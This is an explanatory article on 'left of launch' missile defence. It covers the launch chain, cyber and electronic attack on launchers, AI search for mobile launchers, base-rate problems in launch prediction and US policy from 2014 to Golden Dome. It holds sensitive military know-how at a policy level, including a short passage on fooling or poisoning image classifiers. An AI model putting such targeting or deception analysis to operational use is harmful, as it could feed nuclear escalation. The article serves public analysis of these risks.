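# Disabling missiles before launch with AI-assisted cyber and electronic attack

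## How missiles are launched and what "left of launch" means

"Left of launch" is the United States military's name for any action that stops a missile before it leaves its launcher. The phrase refers to a timeline that runs from the building of the missile on the left to its impact on the right. Ordinary missile defence works to the right of launch, where radars and satellites detect a missile in flight and an interceptor tries to hit it. Action to the left of launch can mean bombing the launcher, jamming the radio link that carries its orders or corrupting the software that controls it. Since about 2014, American officials have become more interested in jamming and software attacks, and more recently in using artificial intelligence to find launchers, predict launches and discover weaknesses in software.

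"Left of launch" covers two different kinds of missile. Theatre ballistic missiles have short or medium ranges, usually carry conventional explosives, and have been used in several wars. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) carry nuclear warheads, and states keep them as a last resort, as Herbert Kemp notes in the Atlantic Council's *Left of Launch* (2017). Stopping a theatre missile on its launcher is an ordinary act of war against an enemy who is probably already shooting, whereas stopping ICBMs on their launchers means trying to disarm a nuclear power. Much of the controversy arises because methods suited to stopping theatre missiles might also work against ICBMs.

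### The launch chain

Kemp treats the launch as the last step in a long process and argues that every earlier step can be disrupted. The process starts in factories, which make the motor, guidance unit and warhead, usually with parts and software from many suppliers. The finished missile then goes into storage, at a depot or in the permanent garrison of the unit that will fire it.

A mobile launcher, or transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile. In a crisis, a mobile unit disperses. Kemp describes a brigade that leaves its garrison for one or more forward assembly areas, from which each launcher drives to a separate hide site. Spare missiles, loading vehicles, communications vehicles and maintenance crews follow behind, and sensors might detect their movements and transmissions. But a launcher in its hide site need not emit any signal.

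The crew next prepares for launch by driving to a firing position, raising and checking the missile, entering the target and, with some types, pumping in fuel. The launch order, with any codes needed to authenticate it, must arrive through the command network either before or after the crew leaves cover, depending on the force. Then the crew fires the missile and drives away.

Kemp also includes reloading as a step. The launcher will probably have to meet its loader somewhere, so one or both will be on the road and detectable. If a unit has missiles left, the time after one launch is also the time before the next. An attacker who cannot destroy the launchers may still succeed by pinning them in their hiding places, or keeping them from their loaders, for hours or days. Armed forces call this suppression, and it can reduce the number of missiles fired even if every launcher survives the war.

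### Silos, mobile launchers and fuel

A silo is a vertical shaft in the ground, covered by a massive door of steel and concrete. Satellites can photograph its construction, so an enemy usually knows where it is. Its owner therefore relies on the silo's strength and a fast launch. Only a very accurate or very powerful weapon will destroy the silo, and the missile already stands upright, so it can launch within minutes of an order.

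Missiles at known positions are vulnerable to counterforce, an attack on an opponent's weapons, especially nuclear ones, rather than its cities. A state that fears counterforce worries about whether it could still carry out a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack. Deterrence depends on the opponent believing that this retaliation would come. A state with silos can resort to launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

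Mobile launchers are the other remedy. According to Kemp, America's potential adversaries learned from the 1991 Gulf War that fixed launchers were vulnerable and mobile ones were hard to find. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in that war without a single confirmed kill. But a mobile launcher has little protection apart from concealment, and once it comes out of hiding to set up, almost any weapon that arrives in time can destroy it.

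Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told The Washington Times (2025) that launch preparations are harder to detect for solid-fuel missiles in silos, such as the more than 350 in China's new western fields, and that mobile ICBMs leaving garrison are easier to track. This only appears to contradict Kemp, who is concerned with where the launcher is, while Peters is concerned with whether it is about to fire. An attacker knows where a silo is but gets little sign of when it will launch. A mobile launcher's departure from garrison is a sign of intent, but its location then becomes uncertain. Anyone who wants to act shortly before a launch needs to know both the location and the timing.

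The type of fuel largely determines how long launch preparation takes. A liquid-fuelled missile burns fuel and oxidiser from tanks. Many older types cannot stay fuelled for long, so crews fill them from tanker trucks shortly before firing. Later designs can hold storable propellants in their tanks for years, so liquid fuel does not always mean a slow launch. A solid-fuel missile has its propellant cast into the motor at the factory, so the crew does not need to fuel it. Preparation can then take only minutes, and there are no tanker trucks, which are one of the clearest signs of an imminent launch. An attacker who waits for preparations to begin therefore has much less time to act against a solid-fuel force.

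### Where an attack could act

Bombs, commandos and sabotage are kinetic means. Non-kinetic means produce a military effect without a physical projectile or explosive. The two relevant here are cyber attack and electronic attack. A cyber attack uses software or data to disrupt, corrupt or disable a computer system. An electronic attack uses radio or other electromagnetic energy to jam, deceive or damage equipment. The table compares both with physical attack at each stage of the chain. Its entries are possibilities, and some are unlikely.

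| Stage | Physical attack | Cyber attack | Electronic attack | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Bombing or sabotage of a factory | Corruption of production systems or of software in parts | Little scope | Search for software flaws; mapping of suppliers |
| Storage | Strikes on depots and garrisons | Disruption of maintenance and stock systems | Little scope | Comparison of images over months |
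| Dispersal | Strikes on vehicles on the road | Disruption of movement and supply data | Jamming of radio links between vehicles | Search for launchers; prediction of movements |
| Preparation | Strike on an exposed launcher | Disabling of launch controls | Damage to launcher electronics | Signal analysis; warning of a launch |
| Order | Strikes on command posts | Disruption of the command network | Jamming of command links | Signal analysis; decision support |
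| Firing | Strike in the last minutes | False commands to the missile | Jamming of navigation, with effect after launch | Decision support |

Public accounts of the non-kinetic methods give little detail. In 2016, defence officials told the Washington Free Beacon, for *Pentagon Developing Pre-Launch Cyber Attacks on Missiles*, that such weapons would disrupt or disable launch controls, or send malicious commands that would make missiles blow up on their launchers. They also mentioned using electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy strong enough to upset electronics, against command systems. The officials were describing research aims. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, listed milder effects: intruding into the command network so that the launch order never arrives, and jamming radars and navigation so that missiles already launched miss. Jamming that takes effect after launch is not strictly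 left of launch, but writers on the subject often count it because the same units and equipment would do the work.

The command network for nuclear missiles is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It comprises the sensors, people, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends launch orders. Some states run conventional forces over the same links or from the same bases. Because of this overlap, known as entanglement, an attack on the conventional force also hits the nuclear one, even if the attacker didn't intend it.

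Cyber attack is attractive in theory because it could cause common-mode failure, in which one fault disables many units that share a part, a program or a link. While a bomb destroys one launcher, or perhaps a few parked together, a fault in software that every launcher runs could stop a whole force, including launchers the attacker has not found. This depends on how much the launchers share and on whether the owner notices and repairs the fault. The Washington Times similarly describes the effect of electronic disruption in combat as uncertain, because an adversary will adapt even to disruption that works at first.

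### Where AI enters

*AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, names an action and an AI capability for each stage of a missile launch. It divides the work into intelligence gathering, cyber operations, electronic warfare, kinetic strikes and decision support. It also gives "estimated chances of success", but these are not test results, and a planner could not use them as rates. The essay is more useful for showing where left of launch fits in existing American doctrine. It places it within offensive counter-air operations, which combine attacks on missile systems with the suppression of air defences and with fighters that escort the strike aircraft and clear the sky of enemy planes. The doctrine therefore assumes that any pre-launch attack is part of a large air campaign, so using a software weapon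 on its own would be a departure from it.

The most obvious use of AI is to search for missile units. Kemp argues for using what he calls big data. He says a single observation rarely identifies a missile unit, but many weak ones, combined with knowledge of the terrain and the unit's habits, may show where it probably is. Signal analysis applies the same reasoning to radio emissions, which software can sort by type and origin faster than people can.

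A newer use of AI is finding software flaws. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, have been widening their access to commercial models that can find vulnerabilities and automate parts of cyber operations, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in September 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models". These models need a copy of the software they examine, and a launcher's control program is seldom available. Getting a copy is a task for older kinds of espionage.

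*Missile defense is expanding into the pre-launch window*, a Developments Today retelling of a SpaceNews report from an April 2026 symposium, distinguishes prediction based on slow study of factories and sites from warning shortly before a launch, when analysts may have very little time. Some speakers at the symposium used "left of launch" to mean only knowing more about missiles in advance, without attacking them. Official statements may also use the term this way, so a budget line for "left-of-launch" satellites may pay only for better warning.

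The New Republic's opinion article *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that a product of the American firm Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. The article doubts that this 78 percent accuracy is enough where nuclear weapons are concerned. The doubt is sound, especially because launches are rare. If, for illustration, a state fired missiles on one day in a hundred, and a system was right 78 percent of the time on both launch days and quiet days, it would give about 8 correct alarms and about 218 false ones over 1,000 days. Fewer than 4 alarms in 100 would be real. No public information shows how Rhombus's errors divide between missed events and false alarms, or how many of its predictions concerned missiles, so the overall figure is almost no help in judging the product's worth as a trigger for attack.

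Decision support, the last item in the CSIS scheme, is software that combines such reports and proposes responses. The essay warns that removing people from this step raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. Keeping people involved does not remove the problem of the 218 false alarms, but it gives a person a few minutes to recognise them.

### The 2014 memo and the cost of interceptors

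The policy began with a complaint about the cost of missile defence. On 5 November 2014 Admiral Jonathan Greenert, the chief of naval operations, and General Raymond Odierno, the army chief of staff, sent Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel a memo on missile defence strategy. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Cost Rises Amid Concerns* quotes them as calling the existing approach "unsustainable in the current fiscal environment". The Missile Defense Agency alone was then receiving $7.9 billion a year. USNI News (2015) also quotes their complaint that ballistic missile threats "continue to outpace our active defense systems". The two chiefs asked for a more affordable approach that would include left-of-launch and other non-kinetic means. The New Republic believes this was the first public use of the term "left of launch".

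Hagel did not concede the main point. Reuters obtained his reply, which said that a review had found the existing policy sound but recommended updating a 2011 study in time for the 2017 budget (*Pentagon plans hard look at missile*, Lincoln Daily News, 2015). The chiefs also had a stake in the matter, because their services supplied the ships and Patriot batteries that regional commanders kept requesting and bore the wear from deploying them.

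Others with less at stake made the same case. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, judged in 2014 that the contest heavily favoured the attacker, "barring technological breakthroughs", so spending more on active defence imposed costs mainly on the United States. CSBA's *Throwing Money at Missile Defense Won't Fix It* repeats this judgement. Admiral William Gortney, who commanded the defence of North America, told a Senate hearing in 2016 that the country was using "very expensive rockets to shoot down maybe not-so-expensive rockets". Brigadier General Kenneth Todorov, a former deputy director of the Missile Defense Agency, conceded in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that one cannot keep buying enough interceptors to stop everything.

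If an enemy fires *N* missiles and the defender fires *n* interceptors at each, at a price of *k* per interceptor, the defence costs *N* × *n* × *k*. Stopping a fraction *f* of the missiles before launch saves that fraction of the cost. For example, defending against 100 missiles with two interceptors for each, at an assumed $4 million per interceptor, costs $800 million. Stopping 30 of those missiles before launch saves $240 million, minus the cost of the pre-launch attack. Non-kinetic weapons are appealing because, as Breaking Defense described them, they use up no ammunition except electricity.

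However, the $240 million saving comes from firing fewer interceptors, whereas the chiefs were concerned about buying them. A defender who trusts the 30 percent figure can buy 140 interceptors instead of 200, but if the cyber attack then fails, there will be no interceptors left for 30 of the missiles. To save money in the budget, a government must be confident years in advance that the attack will work, which is hard when the weapon is secret, perishable and largely untested. The electricity may be cheap, but the attack also depends on years of expensive intelligence work, which the enemy's next software update may undo.

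Secrecy makes this harder. Rear Admiral Archer Macy, who had directed the Pentagon's joint missile defence organisation, told Breaking Defense that very few people knew what some of the non-kinetic capabilities were, and that those who would need them in an attack had to learn about them beforehand. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, was more enthusiastic and said he did not really want a kinetic solution. But most of the retired commanders who spoke alongside Macy held that interceptors and non-kinetic weapons complement each other. On that view, pre-launch attack usefully reduces the number of missiles that interceptors must stop, but barely changes the cost of buying interceptors.

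### From the 2019 review to Golden Dome

The Missile Defense Review, which the first Trump administration published in January 2019, made attack before launch a regular part of missile defence. The Department of Defense's *MDR Fact Sheet* (2019) lists "attack operations to defeat missile threats prior to launch" among the elements of the strategy, for use if deterrence fails. David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon policy official, explained in CSIS's *The 2019 Missile Defense Review* that these operations would be combined with active defences (interceptors) and passive defences, such as hardening and dispersal.

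The 2014 memo had listed left of launch together with "other non-kinetic means", but the review's attack operations plainly included bombs and missiles. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted in The New Republic, called the result "a kinetic version of left of launch" and saw a first-strike capability in it. The review was meant more narrowly for a conflict with a "rogue state" or within a region, but as the political science site Good Authority pointed out, whether a conflict is regional or strategic is a matter of perception. Russia and China have since jointly objected to the American plans.

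In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for a national missile shield, which his administration later named Golden Dome. The order requires the system to "defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase". The boost phase is the first minutes of flight, while the motor burns. The New Republic reports an expected cost of $185 billion, though some analysts expect closer to $3.5 trillion. It gives 2028 as the expected date for a first capability and 2035 for the whole system. Most of the visible spending is on satellites and interceptors.

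The share of the programme devoted to pre-launch attack is undisclosed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in one interview that "left of launch counterattacks" will be part of it, but when another questioner asked how, he answered, "Can't talk about it." General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command has spoken of moving the engagement "to the left, and eventually left of launch", which suggests an ambition more than a finished capability. Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Washington Times that left of launch would surely be part of the approach, but that nobody outside yet knew how much emphasis it would get relative to the other phases of flight. Official enthusiasm is poor evidence of what the United States can do, because officials would say much the same things whether the secret part of the programme were large or small.

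Cyber policy has moved in the same direction. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy prioritises pre-emptive disruption and offensive operations, according to *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. A Pentagon strategy was due that summer. In June its sponsor, Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, promised that it would set out how AI should serve the cyber force, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD cyber strategy will set a ‘clear and specific vision’ for AI* (2026). In September Defense One expected publication within days and described a plan to prepare cyber operations alongside airstrikes, as officials said had happened in Venezuela and in the campaigns against Iran. No report of the strategy's release had appeared by early December 2026, though it may have been released quietly or in classified form. The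 public previews describe disrupting an enemy's communications and computers in general and do not mention missile launchers.

In September, Sutton said of commanders' requests for cyber operations, "The demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*), which bears directly on the cost argument. Greenert and Odierno had described a similar shortage of missile defences twelve years earlier, when they proposed non-kinetic weapons as part of the solution.

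## Finding mobile launchers with machine learning

To bomb a launcher, an attacker must know its position to within a few metres. Jamming allows a larger error, but radio energy weakens with distance and hills block it, so the aircraft or vehicle carrying the jammer must still come within range of the launcher's receiver. A cyber attack may not require a position at all, because a common-mode failure could disable hidden launchers as well as visible ones. The attacker would still struggle to tell which launchers had stopped working without finding some of them.

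An attacker must find a mobile launcher before bombing or jamming it. Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, said that AI makes it possible to "find the needle in the haystack". In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) largely rejects this hope. How well AI can find launchers depends on what the sensors collect, how reliably software can recognise a launcher in that data, and how long the launcher stays where it was found.

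### What the sensors can detect

Satellites that take ordinary photographs have become small and cheap. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites, first launched in 1986, with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre, and Planet's 21 SkySats together pass over a given place about six times a day. But a camera needs daylight and a fairly clear sky, and places on land have both for an average of about 30 percent of hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous photography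 from orbit would pose no great threat to a nuclear force. That seems right for an attack that must hit everything at once, but a state hunting theatre launchers one at a time can wait for a gap in the clouds.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path, as if one very long antenna had received them, to produce a detailed image of the ground. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the small change in frequency that their motion adds to the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed changes the frequency far more than the vehicle's does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at only 8 km/h. Moving-target radar does not detect a parked launcher, though a synthetic aperture image may show it unless it is under a roof or in a tunnel.

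Cost used to rule out a large radar constellation. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied satellites for tracking mobile launchers. A set of 21 would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each covers about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's satellites would have covered. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, costing $0.5 billion to $1 billion, so the price of scanning a square kilometre has fallen by half at most, before adjusting for inflation. The main benefit of using many small satellites is that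 they can visit a place more often than a few large ones can.

Aircraft and drones can carry radar much closer and watch one area for hours, but they cannot operate over an adversary's territory in peacetime, and in war they must survive its air defences. Software can also locate a transmitter if several satellites receive the same signal. Launch units can respond by sending very short bursts, changing frequency, using buried cables or keeping silent.

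The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) argues that none of these technologies will deliver a breakthrough on its own. It predicts that tracking will improve through repeated detections by many kinds of sources, including drone video, mobile phones, security cameras, hacked computers and informers.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated what such a network could do against North Korea, a small country. According to Loss, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of its roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Adding four drones outside its airspace and four inside would give nearly continuous coverage of about 97 percent. Loss objects that these figures measure only coverage. The calculation assumes that a person or machine will recognise a launcher once a sensor has captured it.

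### From image to target

Detection software first marks everything in an image that might be a vehicle, and classification software then assigns each one a type. Fusion software combines the result with other evidence, such as a radio signal from the same valley. Tracking software links sightings of the same vehicle into a path, so that analysts don't have to identify it again every time it appears. The Pentagon's Project Maven has applied this general kind of software to drone video since 2017.

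Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Engineers show the network many images that people have labelled "launcher" or "other vehicle", and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The trained network gives each new image a score, and the operators choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. Setting it lower catches more launchers but also flags more ordinary trucks.

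Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms when launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 trucks, and a detector catches 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the trucks. It misses 5 launchers and produces 95 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 9 percent of the alarms are real, although the detector classifies about 99 percent of all the vehicles correctly.

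Fetter and Sankaran are more pessimistic, saying that a detector that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every true one. At that error rate, the 100,000 trucks in the illustration would cause only 10 false alarms. The results differ because Fetter and Sankaran's ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, while the illustration has a thousand. The number of vehicles in the search area therefore matters as much as the quality of the software, and ruling out nine-tenths of the roads reduces false alarms as much as cutting the detector's error rate by nine-tenths.

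American planners prepared for the 2003 invasion of Iraq in roughly this way. Loss quotes an account in which fifteen intelligence agencies and commands mapped likely launch areas, routes and hiding places. No Scuds appeared, so the method was never tested.

Fusion can also cut the false alarms. Suppose a second sensor performs as well as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's. If the system raises an alarm only when both agree, it flags about 90 launchers and 10 trucks, so nine alarms in ten are now real. But it misses about 10 launchers, up from 5 with one sensor. That trade-off is excellent for an air force hunting conventional missiles, but poor for a state that fears nuclear retaliation from any launcher it misses.

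The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is also optimistic. A tanker truck that has the length and shape of a launcher in one radar image will probably have them in the next, so a second radar helps less than calculated. An infrared camera or a radio intercept would help more because it measures something else.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

A correct identification is useful only while the launcher stays near where the sensor found it. Suppose a launcher drives off at 40 km/h immediately after a sighting. After *t* hours, it could be up to *r* = 40*t* km away. In open country, it could be anywhere within a circle of area π*r*². If it is on a single road with no turnings, it must be somewhere on a stretch of length 2*r*.

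| Time since sighting | Roughly the gap between visits with | Greatest distance driven | Area in open country | Length of a single road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A drone patrolling nearby | 3.3 km | 35 square km | 6.7 km |
| 30 minutes | 50 satellite passes a day | 20 km | 1,257 square km | 40 km |
| 4 hours | 6 satellite passes a day | 160 km | 80,425 square km | 320 km |

The search area grows with the square of the delay, so waiting six times as long means searching 36 times as much ground. Real launchers are heavy and keep mostly to roads and firm tracks, so the true search area lies somewhere between the circle and the single road. Even so, the 50 passes a day in Lieber and Press's calculation are less impressive than they seem, because they leave a gap of nearly half an hour between passes.

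The gap between passes is only part of the delay. A ground station has to receive the data, software has to process it, a person will probably want to check it, and a weapon has to reach the target. Long-range ballistic missiles fly for 20 to 40 minutes, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. An attacker could compensate by destroying every place the launcher might have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off them.

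Sending corrections to the weapon in flight would be far more economical, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the link. An armed drone already overhead avoids most of the delay, but this works only where air defences have failed.

### The dispute over training data

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* (War on the Rocks, September 2019), Rafael Loss and the computer scientist Joseph Johnson argued that AI could not find launchers reliably enough for a disarming strike. Their main objection was that photographs of trucks are plentiful, while confirmed photographs of launchers are few and may not include every model. A network trained for overall accuracy will then tend to label launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the illustration above, a program that never reported a launcher would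 be right 99.9 percent of the time. Engineers can add artificial images of launchers, but then the network starts flagging trucks that resemble those images.

They also noted that a picture shows a vehicle's shape, which does not always reveal what the vehicle is for. Sharper pictures do not necessarily help, since they contain more irrelevant detail for the software to sort through. However well the software performs in simulations, nobody can test it under real conditions beforehand, because a disarming strike happens only once.

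Loss and Johnson's best argument is that a rehearsal is impossible, and better software does little to weaken it. The imbalance between trucks and launchers is a familiar problem, and engineers can reduce it by penalizing a missed launcher much more heavily than a false alarm during training, although this can't supply a view of a launcher that nobody has photographed. Loss and Johnson also argue that AI solutions scale badly, using the example of a salesman who seeks the shortest route through 60 cities and faces more possible routes than there are atoms in the known universe. The analogy is poor because software can classify vehicles one at a time, so twice as many images take about twice as much work.

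Zachary Kallenborn, a freelance analyst, replied in the same magazine a month later with *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019). He accepted most of the technical difficulties but argued that AI would not have to overcome them alone. Spies, aircraft and other sensors can supply training data, and the states with the best intelligence services will have the best data. Analysts can check what the software finds and use their knowledge of an enemy's habits to narrow the search. Groups of cheap drones with different sensors can inspect doubtful cases. He added that an attacker needs to know where all the launchers are at only one moment, so the system does not have to work every day.

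The reply is persuasive about false alarms but less so about time, and Kallenborn partly concedes this when he says that verification adds to the delay. If checking each of the 1,095 alarms in the first illustration takes one minute, one analyst would need about 18 hours. A hundred analysts would finish in 11 minutes, but in that time a launcher moving at 40 km/h could reach any point in an area of about 170 square kilometres. More analysts or continuous tracking would help, but the tracking would have to follow many vehicles at once.

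Much of the disagreement comes from the different standards each side applies. Loss and Johnson ask whether AI can guarantee that an attacker finds every launcher, which it plainly cannot. Kallenborn asks whether AI could sometimes find enough of them to tempt an attacker to strike, which is much harder to rule out. Neither standard applies to theatre missiles with conventional warheads, because an air force gains a great deal by finding even half of those launchers.

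The research organisation RAND held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists in 2017 and published a report the following year. Government Executive's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* summarises it. The report held that a modest improvement in combining data about missile positions could make a state feel much less secure. That state would only have to believe that its opponent's tracking system works. This claim is about fear, so it does not show that anyone can find the launchers.

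Some of the scepticism from 2019 is now outdated. Loss and Johnson wrote that AI could not easily transfer knowledge from one area to another, but one general-purpose model can now converse, write software and solve advanced mathematical problems. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) conclude from this progress that deep learning will solve any task on which success is measurable, given enough computing power and data. Success at recognising launchers can be measured in a laboratory, but Loss and Johnson doubted that there would be enough data, and an enemy who hides his launchers is trying to keep it scarce.

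An American Air Force experiment, which became public in 2021, shows how this can go wrong. Fetter and Sankaran report that engineers trained a target-recognition program on data from a sensor used to find a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, and it performed well under those conditions. On data from a sensor used to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 percent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 percent. Today's networks may handle a change of angle better. The false confidence is more worrying, because fusion software uses such figures to set how much weight each sensor gets.

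Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has improved since then. Kallenborn points out that the sensors and training data are probably secret, because an enemy that knew about them would change its behaviour. A high score on a public collection of radar images would not be conclusive. A meaningful test would use launcher types, landscapes and viewing angles absent from the training images, with crews who were trying to hide.

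### Decoys, tunnels and disguise

Iraqi crews hid their mobile launchers successfully in 1991. Loss quotes the Air Force's own survey of the war on the results of about 1,500 strikes against the Scud force. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so, but most of these appear to have been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects with similar infrared and radar signatures. The aircrews hit real objects but misidentified them, so better aim would not have helped.

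Fetter and Sankaran think disguising a launcher as an ordinary vehicle can be more effective than making ordinary objects look like launchers. They cite a Soviet programme of the 1980s to build a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked from outside like a common articulated truck. It would have weighed about the same as a loaded truck and shared the roads with hundreds of thousands of them. It would have been indistinguishable from them in satellite images of any resolution. The method suits only small missiles, because the largest ones need vehicles that nobody would mistake for commercial traffic. A disguised launcher may also travel with escorts and communications vehicles, so searchers can use sensors to look for the group.

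Camouflage nets, radar-absorbing materials and jammers make launchers harder to detect. A state can also scatter false transmitters to mislead satellites that locate radio signals. Fetter and Sankaran believe it would be fairly cheap to deploy hundreds for every real one, with generative AI producing convincing traffic for them to send. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects states to also fabricate matching images, voices and messages to give a false picture of where a missile force is and how ready it is. Such a forgery would have to be consistent across all the attacker's sensors, which is the main reason for an attacker to use many of them.

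Tunnels make launchers harder to track more than they make them harder to recognize. When a launcher drives in, the track ends, and the attacker must watch every exit and decide whether the vehicle that comes out is the one that went in. But tunnel entrances are fixed, so satellites can find them in peacetime and aircraft can bomb them on the first day of a war. A blocked tunnel may keep a launcher out of action for some time without destroying it.

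Researchers have shown that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it, and some have produced the effect with physical objects such as altered stop signs. A change designed to fool one network often fools others. Fetter and Sankaran infer that a capable state could build a substitute for an opponent's classifier, practise against it, and then deceive the original without having had access to it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) add in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing.

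Deceiving a real surveillance system would be harder than deceiving a classifier in a laboratory. A painted pattern that confuses a camera does not change the radar echo, and it has to work from whatever angle the next satellite passes. Neither attackers nor defenders have a general solution. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 published methods of protecting classifiers, but note that nobody has found an attack that works against every defence.

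Accidents can have the same effect as deliberate tricks. In 1991, Iraqi Scuds tended to break up as they fell, and the debris confused the software of the American Patriot interceptors. That war lasted long enough for engineers to correct the problem with eleven modifications.

The opposing case is that the searcher can adapt faster. In the 2026 essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that satellites and AI image analysis could find most launchers even after they had dispersed. While granting that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, pimpale expects a country with a large lead in AI to counter them even faster. However, the searcher cannot counter a trick before seeing it. As Fetter and Sankaran note, a state may keep its best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, and the run-up to a nuclear war would leave no time to learn. In a long conventional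 war, adapting faster would be a real advantage.

The same essay points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. An attacker who struck by surprise would know where the launchers were and avoid most of the difficulties described here. Those difficulties arise once the launchers have dispersed in a crisis, which is also when an attacker is most likely to want to find them.

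### Predicting a launch

Predicting a launch is a separate task from finding a launcher, and a correct prediction may not locate the launcher precisely enough for an attack. Prediction software searches for signs of preparation, such as fuel deliveries, unusual traffic at a base or a change in radio activity, and estimates whether a missile will soon be launched. By 2018 the American military was training algorithms to search satellite images and other data for such signs in North Korea and elsewhere.

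Training data are even scarcer here than for recognition. A launcher can appear in thousands of photographs, but each launch is a single event, and the available examples are mostly peacetime tests. Unlike a test crew, a crew preparing to fire in a war expects bombers to arrive, and may skip or hide the steps that the software has learned to look for. Time is also short. Government Executive reported that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in January 2018 that the United States would have less than 15 minutes of warning before a North Korean launch. Software could extend the warning by relying on earlier signs, but these are more ambiguous, because launchers also leave their garrisons for exercises.

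The best-known commercial product in this field is Ambient, the Rhombus Power system with the reported 78 percent success rate. The company's chief executive, Anshuman Roy, gave the figures behind that rate in a podcast interview, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*. They cover Ambient's predictions in general rather than missile launches specifically. If 50 of the roughly 32,000 predictions had concerned missile launches, the difference between getting all 50 right and all 50 wrong would have changed the overall success rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

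When launches are rare, a useless forecast can score well. If a country launches missiles on 20 days in a year, a forecaster who says every evening that there will be no launch the next day will be right on 345 days out of 365, or about 95 percent of the time. That is higher than Ambient's 78 percent, even though the forecaster never predicts a launch. Judging a warning system requires knowing what share of launches it predicted, what share of its alarms preceded a launch, and how many hours ahead those alarms came.

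Rhombus's individual successes also don't establish how reliable its forecasts are. The company has advertised that Ambient predicted all of North Korea's launches over a period beginning in December 2023. Even if that is true, a system that raised an alarm every day would have done the same, so the claim doesn't establish how often Ambient raised false alarms. Rhombus became known as well for forecasting the date of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within a day, with a stated certainty of 80 percent, but one correct forecast isn't enough to tell whether that figure was accurate.

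The New Republic also reports a different use, described by Rhombus officials. They say the company helped calm fighting between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that observers might have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This claim is as hard to check as the others. But a government that waits because of such a finding can keep watching the bases and change its mind, which it cannot do after attacking them.

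## Cyber attacks on launchers and missile programmes

To stop launchers without finding them, a cyber attacker must learn how their computers work and get software or data into them, usually long before a war. The main public evidence that anyone has done this to a missile force comes from North Korea's test failures in 2016 and an American operation against Iran in June 2019. Both cases are weaker evidence than later accounts suggest.

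### What an attack requires

The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the launch system, including which computers take part in a launch, which software versions they run, and what the crew would do if a screen went blank. A crew that can enter the missile's target and fire by hand may lose only a few minutes. The attacker also needs a way to get code or data into the machine, and a flaw in the design or program that lets the code do something the owner never intended. The code must then work reliably at the right time.

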